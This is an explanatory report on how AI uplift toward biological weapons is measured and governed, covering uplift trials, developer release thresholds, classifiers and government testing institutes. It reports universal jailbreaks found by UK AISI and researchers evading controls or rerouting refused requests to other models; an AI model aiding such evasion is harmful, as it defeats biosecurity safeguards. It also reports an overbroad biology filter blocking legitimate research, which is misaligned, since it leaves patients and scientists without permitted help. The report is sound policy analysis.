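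Amazon ran a much larger trial with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes 527 sets of participants, 139 of them assigned to biology. The biology participants had taken at least one university biology course but had not finished a biology degree. Some wrote a plan with a language model from the start, and others wrote one without it and revised it with the model the next day. The graders did not know which plans had involved the model.

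The researchers decided in advance that a gain would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. By that rule, the model gave material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Experts rated its teaching as equal to a specialist's in 19% of the biology cases, compared with 69% in chemistry. The more sceptical of two expert panels gave the model-assisted biological plans, on average, a 7% chance of leading to a delivered weapon.

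This is the best evidence so far that a model can give expert-level instruction without making novices' plans much better. But the rule for judging a model unsafe was strict, so a model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would have passed as safe. Amazon did not name the model, so nobody outside the company can compare it with models on sale.

No participant in any of these trials had to make anything. Graders estimate whether a plan would work and usually give partial credit, but a partly correct plan can fail completely in an experiment. A plan that is 90% right at each of ten steps might score 90%. If each step has a 90% chance of working and all ten must work, the plan succeeds about 35% of the time.

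### Three headlines from one trial

The result of the trial behind the 2.53-fold figure depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the group with only the internet and 63% ± 13% for the group that also had Claude Opus 4.

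The model group scored 63% and the internet group 25%, a ratio of 2.52, which probably differs from the published 2.53 because of rounding. Described as a ratio, the result is that the model made people about two and a half times as good at planning an attack. Described as a difference, it is a gain of 38 percentage points, which gives another impression. The ratio also depends heavily on how well the comparison group does. Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8-fold or less was acceptable and that fivefold or more would create significant additional risk. With the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, so the trial could not have reached the fivefold threshold.

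The same plans can also be compared by success rate. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, so nobody produced a plan that would work, with or without AI. If success means a plan without such a mistake, the success rate was zero in both groups, and the ratio between them is undefined.

A confidence interval gives a third account, because it shows the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose that each ± 13 is a 95% confidence interval. The standard error of each average is then 13 ÷ 1.96, or about 6.6 points, which is 10.5% of 63 and 26.5% of 25. Adding the squares of those two percentages and taking the square root gives a relative error of about 28.5% for the ratio. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 4.4. (It can exceed 4 because the internet group's true average may be lower than 25%.)

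The model probably helped, but the true uplift could be well below or well above the 2.8-fold threshold. Anthropic reasonably concluded that it could not rule out dangerous uplift, even though the estimate of 2.53 was within the acceptable range. The result contributed to the company's decision to release the model with stronger safeguards.

Averages can also mislead when a few people do very well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial with 20 novices in which the two groups' mean scores were 6.6 and 0.4, a ratio of more than 16. The median was zero in both groups, so the typical participant scored zero with or without the model. The average still matters for security, because one capable attacker is enough, but an average over 20 people can depend on one or two of them.

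### A trial in a real laboratory

In the most realistic test, people do the work with harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. Before 2026, the public studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer, or tested only short tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site organised the study, and the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio funded it.

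The participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They had to teach themselves to measure small volumes of liquid, keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. They also had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

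The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half, so the trial does not establish that AI gave no uplift.

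Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting far more people to succeed, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). People with AI also finished the cell culture task about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

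After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a fivefold benefit on tasks like these is very unlikely for those users and AI models.

Even this trial simplified the real problem. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, set the tasks separately and shortened some of them, so nobody had to complete a whole project. That would tend to make success easier than in real life. But participants could use AI only during sessions, had eight weeks and worked alone, while an attacker might have longer and could recruit help. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one of the trial's senior authors says it is still unclear whether such studies overestimate or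 underestimate AI's real-world effect.

### Why the laboratory results look so different

The laboratory trial's result contrasts most sharply with that of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which novices worked at computers on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The bottom of that interval is just above the top of the laboratory trial's range for a typical task. However, the two ratios measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests and laboratory work.

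One explanation is that novices don't get models to perform as well as they do on benchmarks. Specialists write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the necessary details. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details to include. In the computer trial, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture.

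Sceptics' preferred explanation is physical skill. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos can show hand movements and what healthy cells look like. This fits the argument about tacit knowledge. But more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that critics group together skills of very different difficulty. Routine techniques, it says, take days or weeks to learn, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented can take years of experience, and an attacker might need only the routine techniques.

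The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. They focused on the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer.

The original analysis suggested that this choice had caused little trouble. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 had asked for the correct pieces but only 12 finished the task, so hands-on work seemed to be the obstacle. However, Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so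 the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The 41% may overstate novices' ability, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. But the finding changes what the trial implies about newer models. A more accurate model could help at once if wrong advice caused many of the failures, whereas better AI would help only slowly if poor manual technique caused most of them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly worded questions better. The reanalysis tested the advice and not new participants, so whether novices would finish the work with these models is not yet known.

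### Results that arrive after the models have changed

By the time a careful trial appears in print, developers have usually replaced the models it tested.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Models from summer 2023 | January 2024 |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4 | January 2024 |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8–10 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
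| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, in a laboratory | Mainly o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 generations | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Biologists with doctorates | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 sets of participants across four weapon types | Unnamed model, before release | July 2026 |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Beam | November 2026 |

Developers' own trials are the most current because they can test a model before its release, but they tend to be small, and the companies are testing their own products. The independent laboratory trial was far more rigorous but used much older models. The newest were GPT-5, which participants received on day 28, and Claude Opus 4.1, which they received only in the last week. Both were about six months old when the results appeared in February 2026.

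The GovAI author recommends running such trials every six months alongside the faster tests, and says that a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, is a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts. The expert trials seem more urgent, because almost everything known about uplift in a laboratory concerns novices, while the 2024 OpenAI trial and the 2026 Anthropic trial both suggest that trained biologists gain from AI too. Trained biologists also need less help to cause harm, since they start much closer to being able to do it.

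### What experts think the risk is

None of these tests measures how likely an attack is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

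The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The institute and SecureBio concluded from their own testing that o3 already met this condition. The experts also thought that combining safeguards on AI models with mandatory synthesis screening could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

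These numbers are opinions about an event with almost no history, and individual estimates varied widely around the median. They also link the risk to a question set, the kind of test that gives the least evidence of what a person can do. The Active Site trial was a rare chance to check such forecasts against a result. Before the outcome was known, experts and forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

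The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also said they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift.

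## How AI developers made biological risk a condition of release

Worrying test results keep a model off the market only if a rule requires the developer to act on them. The leading companies began writing such rules for themselves in 2023. Under these rules, which Anthropic calls if-then commitments, a company must introduce stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a dangerous weapon. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind later adopted a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework.

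### From a threshold to a release decision

The developer first writes down a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. Staff and outside specialists then test the model. No test can show directly whether a model would help someone carry out an attack, so the developer has to judge whether the evidence puts the model safely below the threshold. If it doesn't, the developer must add the safeguards or hold the model back.

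Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company dropped that approach and required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. As it stood in 2025, the policy allowed the release of a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or of one that had passed a threshold but had the required safeguards. A model therefore needed the safeguards if the evidence did not show whether it was dangerous or safe.

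That seems the right way to treat evidence as imprecise as that from the uplift trials. But it leaves a lot to the judgement of Anthropic's own staff, because the company thought the science too immature to specify how far below a threshold was far enough. The tests could also understate a model's abilities. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

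OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. It requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches High. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

### What the thresholds cover

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the new definition of "High" for biology and chemistry. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

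| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "Create known biological or chemical threats" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Create/obtain and deploy" weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None given |
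| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Develop and deploy a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI's novice threshold covers only help with creating a threat, while Anthropic's also requires help with deploying it. OpenAI's definition compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, whereas most uplift trials compare it with today's internet. A new model can therefore count as High even if it offers no more than a rival's free chatbot.

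AI Lab Watch objected that OpenAI's definition does not say whether the model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the same post, it considered biological misuse fairly low-stakes for models that a company hosts itself, because small incidents would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. That argument is less reassuring for biology than for most kinds of misuse, since the first serious incident could be a pandemic.

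Anthropic has changed its wording more often. Its thresholds once covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but now cover only chemical and biological weapons. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Its threshold for novel weapons now covers similarly capable attackers.

Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold on May 26, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold had applied to AI that could "significantly help" attackers seeking such weapons, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two weeks later. In August it reported that its models might significantly help those attackers but did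 not meet the new threshold.

Anthropic probably could not have said the same under the old wording. It says the new text more closely tracks the threat it is concerned about, and "significantly help" was certainly vague. Anthropic still blocked almost all biology in Fable 5 at release. But a model over the threshold would have raised a harder question about theft. For models at that level, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

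### The first activations

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards stricter than its baseline. The company could no longer rule out that the model gave novices dangerous uplift, though it had not found that it did. This was partly because of the trial with the 2.53-fold result.

Anthropic had outlined the safeguards the previous October. Automated filters called classifiers check requests and answers as they appear, slower monitoring looks for patterns that the filters miss, and staff respond quickly when somebody finds a way past the safeguards. Vetted users can get looser settings. ASL-3 also includes security measures to stop thieves from copying the model.

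In the same month as the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of novices using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because the filters failed than because someone stole the model. The argument about novices is coherent, but Anthropic should have expected some suspicion for loosening the standard just as it took effect.

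In June 2025, OpenAI executives warned publicly that coming models would probably trigger the company's High classification for biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI noted that access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier, but not an absolute one. The first High rating followed that summer. The company has since applied the same caution to cyberattacks, announcing in 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a new model.

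Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biology classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, almost the whole first year of ASL-3. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker.

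Anthropic then used a model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap very probably had not increased real-world risk, but that other gaps were now more likely to exist. It had overlooked these platforms in its first risk report, in February.

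Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and nobody outside the company could have found it. In April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, gained the power to request an outside review of the risk reports. The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not used that power.

### What happens when a rival is less careful

A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, it added that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025).

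Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, it had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

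Little changed for models that could help novices with biological weapons, because Anthropic still plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The retreat affects more advanced systems. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it cannot yet match. Neither condition is met in a close race where even one rival is careless, which is when delaying would put Anthropic at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

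### One model sold as two products

By 2026, developers releasing a model often had to decide which users should get which version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on June 9 that Fable 5 would automatically pass some requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a less capable model. Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of approved organisations.

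Their successors, released in November, follow the same plan. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, but life scientists who want Mythos must apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

The arrangement lets most customers use a model that Anthropic might otherwise have kept from them. The safeguards are the only difference between Fable, the public product, and Mythos, which Anthropic considers too risky to sell openly, so Fable users would have Mythos's abilities if the filters failed.

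The restricted models may not stay far ahead for long. On a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, while Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary range, scored 82.6% with its safeguards removed. One benchmark is weak evidence about weapons risk, but the result suggests that abilities that justify vetting for one model can soon appear in a cheaper one, which will then need strong biology safeguards too.

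### What the refusals cost scientists

Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash from researchers to the launch of Fable 5. The model blocked far more than questions about weapons, and people who asked about symptoms or laboratory results could be switched to the weaker model.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic explained that it had deliberately started with a very broad filter because building a precise one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It had since rewritten the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests.

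The improvement mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Fable still passed on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic acknowledged that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Some legitimate work looks dangerous because it involves pathogens or toxins. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom.

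The people who could have used the model best therefore lost the most. That August, Anthropic offered academic laboratories up to $50,000 in credits per project but limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models. It was setting up an access programme with the US government and had just enrolled the first participants. In September, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme as invitation-only and advised researchers to record every fallback, because switching models partway through makes a study harder to reproduce.

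Researchers can now apply for access, but vetting probably favours large institutions with compliance staff over small laboratories. Anthropic has not published how many projects were delayed or stopped by refusals. The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter is triggered, not how much useful research it still blocks.

### Working scientists and the limits of filtering

Filters work best against people who ask for something obviously dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five harder cases. All involved working scientists who evaded Anthropic's controls to use Claude from places where the company does not offer its services. Their research could have supported the development of biological weapons, but it also had plausible medical or scientific uses. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their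 names, institutions and countries.

The classifiers worked in two of the cases. In one, they blocked the requests that prompted the investigation. In the other, they limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models for weeks, and the company judged the help the researcher received to be mostly clerical. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the first case, but the operator was back within days, sending refused requests to other, more permissive models.

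In the other three cases, the work went ahead largely unhindered. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic had built its classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were specialists whose research could lead to either a treatment or a harmful agent. Filters designed for the novice threshold do little to stop the people covered by the novel-weapons threshold.

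Anthropic concluded that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in such work, and that advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells that kind of access, but the cases support the argument. Vetting can take into account who is asking and where they work, while a filter is applied only to the text of a request.

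Vetting also has weaknesses. At least one of the researchers worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, so knowing the employer would not have been enough to vet that person. The contractor episode had already shown how poor screening can be when a company leaves it to others. In the two cases with the least blocking, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on location, so a scientist doing the same work in a supported country might not have broken any rule.

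The five cases were also selected from a larger set. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company did not present the five cases as evidence of an imminent attack.

### What developers do outside their models

Safeguards on one company's models cannot stop people from using another's, which gives developers a reason to support other defences. OpenAI argues that AI needs to strengthen societies' resilience to biological threats faster than it increases the risk. The company announced its Rosalind Biodefense scheme in May 2026 as part of that strategy.

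OpenAI has since invested in Red Queen Bio and may earn a return, while the OpenAI Foundation has supported SecureBio with a grant.

Anthropic's release policy includes some work on public defences. For the novel-weapons threshold, the company plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them early. Such work is unusual in a policy on releasing software, and by including it Anthropic concedes that safeguards on the model may not be enough. Making recommendations also costs much less than building the detection systems.

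The physician and epidemiologist Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that there were no legal guardrails behind the company's voluntary response to the five cases. Anthropic itself favours outside governance of all the leading developers, preferably under national rules harmonised across countries. Third parties would then decide whether a developer's safety argument was good enough, whereas each company now decides this for its own models.

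## What government AI safety institutes do about biological misuse

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. The UK and the US each announced one in November 2023, and both have worked on biological misuse. Unlike most outside evaluators, the institutes can consult people with security clearances, and companies give them access to models before release. But neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

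### How a government tests a model

A test begins with a voluntary agreement. The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. By the time it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

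The developer then provides the model, often in more than one form. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, companies frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these to find out what a model can do, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked. They also need the protected version to see how hard its safeguards are to bypass. OpenAI worked with the UK institute on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025, focusing on preventing biological misuse. It supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models, as CyberScoop reported.

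CAISI can run tests in classified settings, and experts from across government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. A company's biologists can compare a model's answer with the published literature, but someone who has studied intelligence on past weapons programmes may also know which problems those programmes failed to solve, and so recognise when a model has solved one. No public benchmark could safely include questions about those problems.

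Finally, the testers report to the developer, which decides what to change. The public learns little about most of this work. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on then-unreleased models. Yet most of the model evaluations NIST has listed publicly since CAISI took its new name are of Chinese models.

A bad result doesn't legally oblige an American company to do anything. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. The accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

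### What CAISI published about a Chinese model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a rare look at its biological testing. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI asked it a private set of sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones.

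The comparison is imperfect because the American models ran with their companies' filters switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai might use on its website. CAISI's setup realistically tests what someone who downloads the model would get. But that person could also alter the model to stop it refusing, so its refusal rate matters less than its knowledge.

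The benchmark did not check whether the answers were correct. The assessment includes scores for hacking, software, science and mathematics, but none for the ability to help with a biological weapon. The published results therefore show that GLM-5.2 answers fairly readily, but not whether its answers would be useful. CAISI may have good reason to keep such results private, because attackers could use a public ranking to choose which free model to download.

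### The UK institute

The UK institute grew out of a government taskforce and published its first test results in May 2024. It tested five models on chemical and biological knowledge, among other things, and several answered more than 600 expert-written questions about as well as people with doctoral training. The institute identified the models only by colour. The reference site Longterm Wiki notes that this allowed comparisons but made it harder to hold any company accountable. Later that year the UK and US institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with biology among the subjects.

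In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI reports finding universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. These jailbreaks are becoming harder to find for some models. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

That increase would probably stop many novices, who lack the testers' skill. It would be less effective against a well-resourced group that can keep trying. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. A comparison of two models is also weak evidence of how models perform at companies that invest less in safeguards.

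In October 2026 the government announced a separate body to work on defences. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government wants the lab to attract technical staff from industry and universities and to have enough autonomy to move quickly, as the institute does.

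Only £100 million of the lab's funding of up to £300 million comes from the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the rest as computing, model credits, access and technical support. The lab will therefore depend heavily on two companies whose models contribute to the risk, though it is separate from the institute that tests those models.

### CAISI's biological mandate

In the US, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 made biology an explicit part of CAISI's work. Melissa Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, goes through the relevant provisions. One, in the plan's section on biosecurity, calls for CAISI to work with national security agencies and research institutions on building evaluations and keeping them up to date. Another has CAISI lead the testing of advanced models, with help from agencies that have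 expertise in biological risks. (The same plan covers DNA synthesis screening, in which NIST also has a role.)

Hopkins wanted CAISI to go further and offer tests to the makers of a very small number of biological design tools. These tools are smaller than the leading chatbots, but training on biological data may give them abilities that are more worrying. She also urged agencies to hire people who know both AI and biology instead of relying on generalists.

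CAISI has drawn on outside groups for some of its expertise. It commissioned a benchmark from SecureBio, which also briefed CAISI staff working on biological standards, according to Mueller and Donoughe. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, Scale AI's test of chemical risk.

CAISI recently became CAISSI to match a September order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

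On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance until February 22, 2027. Agreed evaluation methods would be valuable in biology, where the trial of Claude Opus 4 gave very different impressions depending on which statistic people quoted.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

The executive branch created CAISI, so a future administration could reorganise it again or close it. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in June with sponsors from both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0.

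The bill would largely preserve the present arrangement. Developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security, including biological threats. The director could publish the results but would need a company's consent to disclose information the company had supplied. No government body could use that information to regulate the company's related activities, and the bill expressly gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power.

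These protections should make companies more willing to cooperate. But a regulator could not act on evidence a company volunteered, even if that evidence showed a serious biological risk. The only pressure on the company would come from the government's advice and whatever the public learned.

The committee disagreed mainly about money. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. An authorisation sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

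The bill would also let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, for no more than the vice president's salary. The vice president's salary is well below the top of the range Anthropic advertised for its biosecurity team. The fifteen people would have to cover biology, hacking, chemistry, nuclear risks and foreign models. Obernolte proposed removing this cap too, and again withdrew the amendment.

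Obernolte's broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give CAISI more influence. Large developers would have to hire outside auditors certified by CAISI, and CAISI would receive the auditors' findings, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

### Did biology help the institutes survive?

The British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. The announcement listed chemical and biological weapons among the serious risks it would study, and Kyle said it would not focus on freedom of speech. That month the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute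 into CAISI and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Under the announcement, CAISI would nevertheless concentrate on demonstrable risks, including biosecurity.

| Change | Dropped or targeted for removal | Kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | Bias and freedom of speech | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, a new team on criminal misuse |
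| US institute and AI Action Plan, June–July 2025 | References to misinformation, diversity and climate change in NIST's guidance on AI risk | Biosecurity, chemical weapons, cybersecurity, more attention to foreign models |

Work on biological misuse may have saved the institutes. Officials in both countries used the threat of biological weapons to explain what purpose the institutes still served. Research on that threat is easier for a government to defend than research on chatbot bias, because a biological weapon could kill people of any political persuasion.

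But cybersecurity survived as well, and CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment devotes far more space to it than to biology. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements doesn't mention biology. CAISI also appealed to the new administration for other reasons. It compares American models with Chinese ones, and Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government, which suits companies that would otherwise have to deal with several agencies.

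When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he also ended its biosecurity rule that DNA bought with federal research money be screened, although a later order revived the idea. The administration seems to have protected work that it could describe as national security, and biology was one of the easiest examples. Biology probably helped CAISI survive, but the institute might well have survived because of its work on cybersecurity and competition with China alone.

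The British case is weaker evidence. Labour had already governed for seven months when Kyle renamed the institute, which faced no comparable threat. The institute also kept its research on loss of control, including the work of a team that tests how well AI companies monitor their own systems. The House bill, by contrast, names cyber and biological threats but not loss of control.

### Which biological risks should CAISI test for?

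CAISI has so little money that it must choose which risks to test for. Hopkins advised it to make pandemic-level risks its top priority, because nobody can test a model for every ability that might contribute to a biological accident or attack. She argued that running dozens of slow, expensive evaluations would be hard to sustain and could draw attention towards less serious risks. She wanted CAISI to decide which outcomes would be worst and identify the abilities that could lead to them before designing tests.

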